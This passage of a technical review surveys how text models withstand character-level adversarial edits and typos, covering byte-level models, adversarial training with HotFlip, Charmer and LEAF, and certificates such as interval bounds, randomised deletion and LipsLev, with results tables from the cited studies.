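| CaMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 17 | 64 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 | 48 | 65 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 73 | 80 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97 |

These attacks are much larger than a single typo. The inserted diacritics amounted to 10–33% of the text, depending on the model. Many of the "similar" letters differ by a dot that any reader can see and that may turn one word into another. Diacritics can also change a word's meaning, and Alajmi and colleagues used only automatic scores to check the meaning.

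Models that read tokens can apparently learn to tolerate unusual spellings if their training text contains enough of them. MARBERT and AraBERT are both BERT models for Arabic, but MARBERT lost 5 points to diacritics and AraBERT lost 92. Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's resistance to similar-letter attacks to its training on tweets, which contain dialects and mixed scripts. AraBERT was trained mainly on standard Arabic. Zhao and colleagues found that language models cope better with realistic typos than with random letter changes, and suggest this is because the training text probably contains many real typos.

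### Models that read bytes

A model can avoid the tokenizer by reading bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the vocabulary is tiny. In the usual encoding, each unaccented English letter takes one byte, so a byte-level model of English is practically a character-level model.

*ByT5* (2021) compared a byte-level model with mT5, a similar model that reads tokens. The byte-level model was more robust to several kinds of noise, such as deleted characters and random capitals, across tasks and languages.

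Byte sequences are long and therefore expensive to process. The model in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) groups bytes into patches and runs its largest network once per patch. *KazByte* (2026) summarizes how it chooses the boundaries. A small network predicts each byte $x_i$ from the preceding ones and computes the entropy of its prediction,

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the predicted probability of the byte value $v$. A new patch begins wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. If the small network gives one value a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, and with a threshold of 0.6 the patch continues. If four values are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 and a new patch begins. A typo that makes the following letters harder to predict can therefore create extra patches, much as it creates extra tokens. The difference is that the model still reads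 the individual letters in each patch.

*Byte Latent Transformer* compares this model with two token-based models of the same size on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. The average score covers five kinds of noise.

| Model | Unaltered | Average with noise | 10% of characters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, same training data | 79.1% | 56.9% | 53.8% |
| Tokens, 16 times the data (Llama 3.1) | 80.7% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
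| Bytes | 80.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |

With equal training data, the byte-level model did clearly better under noise than the token-based model. A token-based model with 16 times the data matched it on average, so more text can make up for much of the disadvantage of tokens. With equal data, the byte-level model led by only 4.4 points on deletion, the kind of noise most like a typo. The other kinds change capitals, repeat characters or put spaces between all the letters.

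Later comparisons gave similar results. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), every byte-level model was more robust than the token-based one, although all were trained only on clean text. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* reports smaller performance drops for its model when 10% of the characters in each word were shuffled, randomized or deleted. Some of the large differences come from capitalization. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that its byte-level model scored 39.7% on uppercase text and a token-based Llama 3.2 scored 29.6%, on a test where guessing would score 25%.

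*Byte Language Models* (2026) found that a token-based model reached a lower loss than a byte-level model trained with the same amount of compute. Developers can avoid much of the training by converting an existing token-based model, but the result is usually slightly weaker. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B lost an average of 2.9 points on standard tests after conversion. *Bolmo* (2025) also reports that converted models come close to token-based ones.

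The noise tests all used random or uniform changes rather than edits chosen by an attacker, and the search found no test of chosen letter edits on a modern byte-level model. HotFlip's classifier also took letters as input, and it was still vulnerable to such edits. Modern byte-level models were trained on far more text and may resist them better, but they also let an attacker once again score each substitution directly with HotFlip's formula.

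## Training models on edited text

Unlike a spelling corrector, which changes the text, adversarial training changes the model. It adds misspelt text to the training examples, choosing the misspellings that currently hurt the model's performance most.

### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters on one small batch of examples after another. Adversarial training adds an attack to every round:

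1. Take a batch of texts with their correct outputs.
2. Edit each text to raise the loss of the model in its current state.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the clean and edited texts.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the adjusted model.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, write the underlying goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S_x} L(x'; \theta, y) \right]$$

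where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $S_x$ is the set of allowed versions of the text $x$, and $L$ is the loss on the correct output $y$. The attacker looks for the maximum inside the brackets, and training lowers its average over the examples.

The network with a single number as its state illustrates the effect. With $w = 2$, its loss on the correct output "x" is 0.02 for "acc" and 2.24 for the worst single substitution, "bcc". With $w = 0.5$, the loss is 0.24 for "acc" and 0.64 for the worst substitution, which is now "acb". Training on clean text alone would favour $w = 2$, but training on both the clean text and its worst substitution would favour $w = 0.5$, where the average loss is 0.44 instead of 1.13. The network with $w = 0.5$ is more robust but less certain about the clean text. Because the worst substitution depends on $w$, the attacker has to search again whenever the parameters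 change.

These repeated searches take a lot of computation. HotFlip's classifier went through 120,000 news items up to 25 times in training, which means up to three million attacks. A beam search with 20 edits takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes per item, while ordinary training takes one of each. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore trained with a one-shot attack, which computes the gradient once and makes all the best substitutions at once. This attack is weaker because it ignores how each edit changes the effect of the others. A real attacker has far fewer texts to edit and can run the full search, so the model faces stronger attacks in use than in training.

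### Training on random and natural errors

The cheapest edits ignore the model altogether. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, studied five kinds:

- A swap exchanges two neighbouring inner letters in every word of at least four letters.
- An inner shuffle reorders all the letters of a word except the first and last.
- A full shuffle reorders all the letters.
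- A wrong key replaces one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard.
- Natural errors are misspellings that people had made in Wikipedia articles or as language learners. Every word with a recorded misspelling received one, which changed 40–51% of the words in the test texts.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100, here by comparing its sequences of one to four words with those in a human translation.

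All the systems did badly on the altered text. The score of a German-to-English translator that reads and writes single characters fell from 29.97 to 5.68 with swaps and 2.96 with wrong keys. On the same tests, the score of Nematus, which reads pieces of words, fell from 34.22 to 3.39 and 0.61. Google Translate's score fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on French with natural errors, and correcting the text with Google's spelling checker raised it only to 21.4. These tests alter far more text than a small attack does, but people can read much of the altered text. A German speaker correctly translated a scrambled paragraph that all three systems Belinkov and Bisk ran themselves had failed to translate.

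Belinkov and Bisk trained a network of the same basic design as HotFlip's. They replaced the clean training set with a fixed, altered copy and generated no attacks during training. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation, with a row for each network and a column for each kind of test text.

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Inner shuffle | Full shuffle | Wrong key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
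| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Inner shuffles | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full shuffles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Wrong keys | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Full shuffles, wrong keys and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

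Each network handles the kind of error it was trained on, but the protection hardly extends to other kinds. Training on full shuffles also protects against the two milder forms of scrambling, but it lowers the score on text with wrong-key errors from 8.26 to 3.11. Only networks trained on natural errors translate text with natural errors well. This result probably overstates their ability somewhat, because the training and test errors came from the same list, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average.

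The network's weights may explain why the protection is so specific. After training on full shuffles, the weights within each convolutional filter were nearly equal, so the filter roughly averaged the letters regardless of their order. Averaging helps with scrambled words but not with a letter that does not belong in the word. Belinkov and Bisk also built a network that averages letters by design. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the letters were scrambled, but only 4.27 on text with wrong-key typos.

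Natural errors follow patterns that none of the artificial errors imitate. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% reflected pronunciation, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% involved missing letters.

Training on a mixture gave the best average score in the table but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. The resulting network can translate text with several kinds of error, though the experiment did not test it against edits chosen to mislead it.

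### Training on edits chosen with gradients

When training HotFlip's classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the one-shot attack to replace 20% of the characters in each item. They used only substitutions because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate. To test it, they attacked the full test set with substitutions chosen by beam search.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
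|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random substitutions | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With gradient-chosen substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random substitutions gave almost no protection, probably because few resemble the combinations that a beam search finds. Adding noise to the embeddings helped more, but not as much as training on letter edits chosen using gradients. Even the best network failed on more than two-thirds of the attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the use of a fast attack in training and a stronger one in testing.

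In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the training attack faster still. It changes every word once and chooses each edit separately, so it doesn't need to rank edits across the sentence. Training with it took three times as long as usual. Substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps occurred in the same proportions as in natural errors. For comparison, they trained one network on random edits in those proportions and another on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture. They trained a further network, the ensemble, on gradient-chosen edits, natural errors and full shuffles. The table gives BLEU scores for French to English.

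| Trained on | Clean | Natural | Wrong key | Full shuffle | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
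| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on gradient-based edits raised the score on attacked text from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.39 points. It also protected against random edits slightly better than training on random edits did. But it barely helped with full shuffles, which only the networks trained on them could translate. The scores of 7.08 and 13.60 make the two networks trained without gradient-based edits look weaker than they are, because the attacker started from text that already contained the noise used to train them.

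The test attack was the same fast one-shot kind used in training, so the score of 31.94 measures resistance only to that kind of attack. A greedy or beam search might do much more damage, as it did to HotFlip's classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried their attacks on single words only against translation models with ordinary training, so the study does not show whether adversarial training prevents the most harmful mistranslations.

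### Training against single edits

Two later studies used the query attack Charmer to test models that read tokens. In the first, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film review sentences from SST-2 while Charmer made one edit to each sentence. Their training loss, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's outputs for the clean and edited sentences differ. Five other runs trained against TextGrad, an attack that replaces words. The success rates are shares of the sentences that each model classified correctly before the attack, and the word attack in the last column is TextFooler.

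| Training | Clean accuracy | Success with one character edit | Success with word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Out of all sentences, including those misclassified from the start, the ordinary model still classified about 33% correctly after the attack, and the model trained against Charmer about 69%. This gain is much larger than the loss of accuracy on clean text. However, the comparison covers only attacks in which Charmer was limited to one edit.

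Training a model against either character edits or word replacements gave it no protection from the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training against word replacements makes a model more vulnerable to character edits. The evidence for that is thin, since the success rate of character attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points while the standard deviation across the five runs was 4.9 points.

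Charmer is a slow attack to use in training. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, needed a faster one for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. Their method, LEAF, follows the same two steps as Charmer but tests only up to 50 random positions in a caption, and then up to 50 random characters at the best one. The number of versions to test no longer depends on the caption's length, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch together. Training then minimizes

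$$\lVert f_0(S) - f(S') \rVert^2$$

where $f_0(S)$ is the original model's vector for the clean caption and $f(S')$ is the new model's vector for the edited one.

The researchers compared the attacks by training a small CLIP model for one pass through the training data, then using Charmer to make one edit to each news item. "Accuracy under attack" is the share of all items that the model still classified correctly.

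| Attack used in training | Accuracy under attack | Time per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 60.17% | 118 seconds |
| Charmer, 1 position | 60.20% | 15 seconds |
| LEAF, 50 candidates | 59.80% | 3.2 seconds |
| LEAF, 20 candidates | 58.30% | 1.8 seconds |

The final LEAF models made 30 passes over 80,000 captions. At the speeds in the table, the attacks alone would take about 26 days with the full version of Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF. They would take longer for the larger models that the researchers actually trained. Models trained with LEAF's weaker attack were almost as robust as those trained with Charmer. For one of the larger models, training with LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3%.

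Random edits also helped far more in LEAF's experiment than in HotFlip's. With only one candidate, LEAF's edit is random, and training on such edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for 50 candidates. The difference from HotFlip is probably due to the size of the test attack. A random edit can resemble the best single edit fairly well, but random edits seldom resemble a combination of many edits that an attacker has chosen for their combined effect.

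### Language models and typos

Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, does not reliably make it more robust to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that it raises scores on clean text but may make models more vulnerable to typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more robust either.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on about 123,000 examples and altered the instructions in up to 100% of them. One of the six alterations misspelled a quarter of the words, and the other five deleted, inserted, replaced or reordered whole words. When every test instruction was altered, the largest Llama model scored 72.8% on MMLU after tuning on only altered instructions and 71.4% after tuning on unaltered ones. The smallest Qwen model gained 0.3 points. On BBH, a set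 of hard reasoning tasks, it gained 3.2 points and the largest Qwen model gained none. Because the tests mixed all six alterations, these gains are weak evidence about misspellings in particular. The mathematics results are hard to interpret because scores were far lower with a quarter of the instructions altered than with all of them altered.

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained token-based model related to BERT, using HotFlip's selection rule to choose one character edit per training text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The model learned to name the relation between two words from 1,000 training examples. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% on text with deleted letters and from 56.8% to 62.8% on text with swapped letters, while accuracy on clean text stayed at about 90%. Embedding noise alone had almost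 no effect, which agrees with HotFlip's comparison. The test edits were random, so the result does not show how the model would perform against an attacker.

For models that generate text, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write variants of each training example, including paraphrases and typos, and trained on the variant with the highest loss. With 200 examples of questions about tweets, Llama 2 7B's score on text with deleted letters rose from 51.6 to 65.6. Its score on clean text also rose, from 68.1 to 80.8, so the gap only narrowed from 16.5 to 15.2 points. The model mostly became better at the task, and the extra text from GPT-5.2 may explain much of that improvement.

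In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report that training with noise raised accuracy on noisy text by up to 19% without harming performance on clean text. They also suggest why the training noise must match the errors expected in use. At the same corruption rate, character edits change the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletions, so training on missing words exposes a model to much milder changes than typos cause. The literature search found no 2025 or 2026 study that trained a large generative model against character edits chosen by a search as thorough as Charmer's.

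### Why clean performance rises in some studies and falls in others

Training with HotFlip improved accuracy on clean news items, while training with Charmer lowered it on clean film reviews. Edited text may act as regularization, discouraging a model from relying on accidental details of its training examples. This should help most when examples are scarce. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern with embedding noise, whose benefit on clean text grew as the training set shrank. The HotFlip classifier learned only from its news items, whereas the BERT model trained with Charmer had already learned from a large amount of other text and perhaps had less to gain.

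Edited text can also teach a model something false. If an edit turns one word into another and the training label stays the same, the model learns to ignore a real difference. HotFlip excludes edits that form known words, but Charmer does not. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from experiments with LEAF. CLIP identifies an image by comparing it with short captions, so training on edited text can also affect image recognition. Training without a rule against forming known words lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean images from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with the rule lowered it much less.

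The share of clean text in training also matters. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced all of it with edited text, their models lost several points in most cases. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their translation models needed both clean and edited text to keep scoring well on clean sentences.

The way the models were compared may also explain some of the contrast. HotFlip's improvement amounts to about 47 of 7,600 news items and could be partly chance. The ensemble gained 0.27 BLEU for French but lost 0.27 for German and 0.99 for Czech. In the Charmer experiment, the ordinary model was a ready-made BERT from TextAttack, while the new models trained for only one pass over the data. Part of the 5.2-point loss may come from differences in training other than the edited text.

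## Proving that no small edit changes the prediction

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't show whether no harmful edit exists or the search missed one. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a search can miss. It allowed up to three typos in each film review sentence, and each character could be replaced only by one particular neighbour on the keyboard. These limits left few enough versions to test them all. For example, "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions with one, two or three typos.

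A character-level convolutional network with adversarial training classified 74.9% of sentences correctly when HotFlip attacked them. But it classified only 25.8% correctly in every allowed version, so HotFlip had missed a harmful edit in about half of the sentences. Similarly, stronger attacks broke the image defences from six of nine papers accepted at a 2018 conference, months before it took place (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023, *RS-Del*).

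A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same label to every string within edit distance $k$ of a given text. The certified radius is the largest $k$ for which a method can prove this. No attack within that radius can change the label, including attacks not yet invented. The label itself may still be wrong, so researchers report verified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $k$.

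If a method finds no proof, a harmful edit may exist, or the method may be too imprecise to rule one out. Verified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of texts that are safe, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The simplest proof is to test every allowed text, which works for any model and gives an exact answer. But even if each character has only one possible replacement, the longest film review sentence has 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos. The methods below instead calculate limits that hold for all the edited texts at once.

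### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that must contain it. Suppose inputs $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes $2a - 3b$. The result is lowest when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and highest when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it lies between −3 and 2. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input within the original ranges can change the prediction.

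A set of ranges, one for each input number, forms a box. This suits images, where an attacker may change every pixel slightly, but it doesn't suit letters. For example, if the word is "hello" and the alphabet is h, e, l and o, an attacker who may replace one letter could put any of the four letters in any position, so every entry of all five one-hot vectors must range from 0 to 1. Because the ranges don't limit how many positions change at once, the box also contains "eeeee", "oleho" and every other five-letter string. A proof for this box would require the model to give the same label to every text of that length, which no useful classifier does.

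Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a tighter shape. Its corners are the original text and all the texts with one substitution, and it contains every weighted average of these corners with weights that add up to 1. "Eeeee" lies outside, because it needs four complete substitutions. To allow up to $\delta$ substitutions, they move each corner $\delta$ times as far from the original. Let $x$ be the original text as a vector, and $p_1, \dots, p_\delta$ the texts that each contain one of the attacker's edits. The text with all $\delta$ edits is

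$$x + \sum_{i=1}^{\delta} (p_i - x) = \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{\delta} \big[x + \delta\,(p_i - x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average of $\delta$ of the new corners, so the larger shape contains this text.

The program runs each corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every output, and then computes ranges for each later layer. The ranges tend to widen with each layer because the program ignores how the numbers vary together. For ordinary networks they are usually too wide to prove anything. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss. This term is the loss when the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class has its highest.

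The table gives accuracy on clean text, under the HotFlip attack, and over all allowed versions. The limit was three typos for film reviews and two for news items.

| Training | Film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3% | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1% |
| With random typos | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7% | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8% | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6% |
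| With interval bounds | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1% | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1% |

Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on clean film reviews by 5.6 points but made almost every correct answer safe from the allowed typos. This protection covers only one replacement per character. The networks also had few layers, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues expect the bounds to become looser in deeper networks.

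This method does not handle insertions, because a box needs a fixed number of inputs and an inserted letter adds to them. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) adapts the method by running every edited text up to the layer that combines all positions into one vector of fixed length, and calculating the ranges from there. The adapted version works only for a single edit, because moving the corners outwards does not account for several insertions or deletions. It also takes at least as long as testing every edited text directly.

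### Randomised deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues use a vote to certify predictions. They make many copies of a text, delete each character of each copy with probability $p$, and have the model classify what remains. The most frequent label is the prediction.

Suppose an attacker replaces one character. In a share $p$ of the copies, the program deletes that character, and these copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. The edit can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p$ of the votes. With $r$ edits, all the edited characters disappear from a share $p^r$ of the copies. If the predicted label had a share $\mu$ of the votes before the attack, it still has at least

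$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

afterwards. The prediction is safe as long as this is at least one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \mu)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, five edits leave at least 54% of the votes but six might leave only 48%, so the radius is 5. The same formula covers insertions and deletions, although the program only ever deletes characters.

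The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the program cannot classify every possible copy and must estimate $\mu$ from a sample. In the text experiments described below, it used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to compute a lower bound on $\mu$ with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on the full text.

This method suits long inputs. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested it on malware detection, treating programs as sequences of bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. A file of 250,000 bytes would still have about 1,250 left, but a 60-character sentence would usually have none. Even with a unanimous vote, the formula requires deleting at least half the characters to certify one edit and at least 71% to certify two, which would make many short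 texts unreadable.

### Bounding the change per edit

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher introduced, limits how much a single edit can change the model's scores. The margin $g(S)$ is the score of the predicted class for the text $S$ minus the score of another class. The prediction can change only if the margin for some other class falls to 0 or below. LipsLev calculates a number $G$ such that, for any two texts $S$ and $S'$,

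$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le G \cdot d(S, S')$$

where $d$ is the edit distance. Such a number is called a Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is then

$$\left\lfloor \frac{g(S)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

and if there are several other classes, the smallest result counts.

Suppose the margin is 2.7 and $G$ is 1.2. Dividing gives 2.25, so the radius is 2. Two edits can lower the margin by at most 2.4, which leaves 0.3. Three edits might lower it by 3.6, so the method proves nothing about them, though they may well be harmless. (If the division has no remainder, the last edit could produce a tie, so strictly the radius is then one lower.)

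For a convolutional network with $l$ layers, $G$ is a product of factors that follow an edit through the network:

$$G = M(E) \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{l} M(K^{(i)}) \cdot \lVert w_{y} - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert$$

- The embedding factor $M(E)$ is the largest change one edit can make to the embedded text. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one embedding, and a substitution exchanges one for another. $M(E)$ is therefore either the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
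- Each convolution factor $M(K^{(i)})$ is the sum of the sizes of that layer's weight matrices, one for each position in the filter. A filter ten characters wide passes over every letter ten times, so a changed letter can affect ten outputs.
- The output factor is the length of the difference between the final weights for the two classes. It limits how strongly a change in the last layer can affect the margin.

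If these factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.4, for example, $G$ is 1.2.

Multiplying the factors requires a distance measure that works between the layers, where the text is a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to such sequences. Inserting or deleting a vector counts as its length, and replacing one vector with another counts as the distance between them.

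In an ordinary network, $G$ is far too large to be useful. One trained on film review sentences had a $G$ of 129 and classified 87.2% of them correctly, but LipsLev could not certify any. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of each layer by its factor during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy on the same sentences to 66.6%, and LipsLev could certify only a small part of the correct predictions, giving a verified accuracy of 7.2% for one edit.

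The results on AG-News are better. They cover the first 1,000 test items and average three training runs. The network has a single convolutional layer, and the attacker can insert, delete or substitute any character in the data except capitals, which the network reads as lowercase letters. The Charmer row gives accuracy under attack, and the other rows give verified accuracy.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Seconds per item |
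|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer attack | 74.80% | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.32 |
| Testing every edit | 74.80% | 62.07% | too slow | 29.12 |
| Interval bounds, adapted | 74.80% | 29.10% | not possible | 31.54 |
| Randomised deletion | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% | 1.68 |
| LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 |

LipsLev is about 3,000 times as fast as testing every edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a speed-up of four orders of magnitude, but that figure matches two other versions of the network, which have lower accuracy. At distance 1, however, testing every edit is feasible and proves that 62.07% of the items are safe. LipsLev fails to prove more than a third of these safe because its bound uses the worst case at every layer. Its main advantage is at distance 2, where testing every edit takes too long.

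LipsLev's verified accuracy of 13.93% at distance 2 is still low. A program that answered "Sports" to everything would be right about 25% of the time on AG-News, and because no edit could change its answer, its verified accuracy would also be about 25% at every distance. Verified accuracy therefore means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

The comparison is also unfair to the other two methods. Interval bounds work well only on networks trained for them, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found such training impractical with up to 85,686 possible edits per text. They also appear to have run randomised deletion on the networks trained for LipsLev. Huang, Marchant and colleagues instead train their model on texts with deleted characters, because ordinary models usually do badly in the vote. The 87.1% that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues achieved on news items with two typos is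 not comparable either, because their attacker had far fewer edits to choose from.

LipsLev does best on long texts. On a set of 50 news articles, some of them fake, one version of the network had a clean accuracy of 98.00% and a verified accuracy of 75.33% at distance 2, close to its accuracy of 79.33% under Charmer. On 1,000 articles, it could still certify 4.27% at distance 10. The network sums its outputs over all positions, so a long text can have a large margin, while the maximum effect of one edit stays the same.

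These results apply only to small convolutional classifiers. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues added more convolutional layers, up to four, both clean and verified accuracy fell.

### Certificates for recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, a program can calculate ranges for the hidden state one letter at a time, provided it tracks whether the attacker has already used the edit. For example, suppose the network with a single number as its state has $w = 0.5$ and receives the text "acc", and the attacker may substitute one letter.

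| After letter | State without an edit | Range of states after one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.291 | −0.291 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.145 | −0.153 to 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.072 | −0.224 to 0.356 |

Each new range covers two cases. If the edit came earlier, the program calculates the next state from both ends of the previous range. If the edit comes now, the program starts from the unedited state and tries each other letter. The lowest final state, −0.224, gives "x" a probability of 0.526, so no single substitution can change the predicted character from "x" to "y". With $w = 2$ no such proof is possible, because "bcc" changes the prediction.

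Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, certify LSTMs against edits that the user specifies as rules. Altered texts that begin with the same letters share hidden states up to the point where they differ. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), their method, ARC, stores these states instead of recalculating them for each text, which saves time. Zhang and colleagues report high certified accuracy and say their training makes LSTMs more robust to combinations of edits than earlier techniques do. The rules can include insertions and deletions, but Huang, Marchant and colleagues consider the method feasible only for small sets of rules. It therefore does not give a practical certificate against every edit within a given distance.

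Such proofs are especially hard for long texts, because the ranges lose some precision at every step and a real LSTM has hundreds of numbers in its state. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies models that read text in images, found that the share of certified inputs fell faster for models with LSTMs than for a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel.

Training can reduce the problem, at least on short sequences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), an LSTM read three to ten words and had to decide whether the first and last were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between. After training with interval bounds, the LSTM had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test sequences. It had learned to keep the first word in its state and ignore the words in between. This task is much easier than classifying real text.

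*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes other methods for recurrent networks, such as POPQORN, that prove small numerical changes to the input vectors do not change the prediction. These proofs do not cover a substitution, which changes the vector by a large amount.

### Extending the proofs to transformers

LipsLev's formula does not work for a standard transformer. *LipShiFT* (2025), a study of image models, notes that the usual form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no $G$ to divide by. Another form has a finite constant, but it depends on the size of the input, and a tight bound is hard to calculate.

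The tokenizer is a further obstacle, because an edit to one character can change several tokens. BERT reads "inspire" as one token but the typo "inspird" as three, so the typo is at distance 1 in letters and distance 3 in tokens. A certificate for two token edits would not cover it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that extending their method would require a bound on how much a tokenizer can magnify an edit. They also note that transformers have done poorly at classifying text character by character, so removing the tokenizer isn't an easy solution.

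A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no extension of LipsLev to transformers, though it may have missed one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026), a review, describes LipsLev in its discussion of certificates for language models, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a tutorial, calls it a first step towards such certificates. *WARP* (2026) gives certificates for transformers that process text, but they limit how far a vector inside the model may move, and that limit can't be translated directly into a number of letters an attacker may change.

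Two existing methods avoid these obstacles. Robust encodings gave exact guarantees for BERT, but only against a set list of typos. Randomised deletion needs only a model's predictions, so it can certify a transformer as easily as any other classifier, provided the transformer still classifies texts correctly after most of their characters are deleted.

### When a certificate demands too much

A certificate can also rule out correct answers. Huang, Marchant and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which differs by one word from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate for one word edit would force a sentiment classifier to give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label would be wrong. Single-letter edits can have the same effect. "The film is not funny" and "The film is now funny" are at edit distance 1, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot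 have a certified radius of 1 at either. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have a verified accuracy below 100% on data with such sentences.

One solution is to certify only edits that preserve the meaning. Interval bounds allow this in principle, because the program builds its shape from a list of edited texts and can leave out any edit that forms a real word. Randomised deletion and LipsLev depend only on the number of edits, so they cannot make exceptions for particular words.

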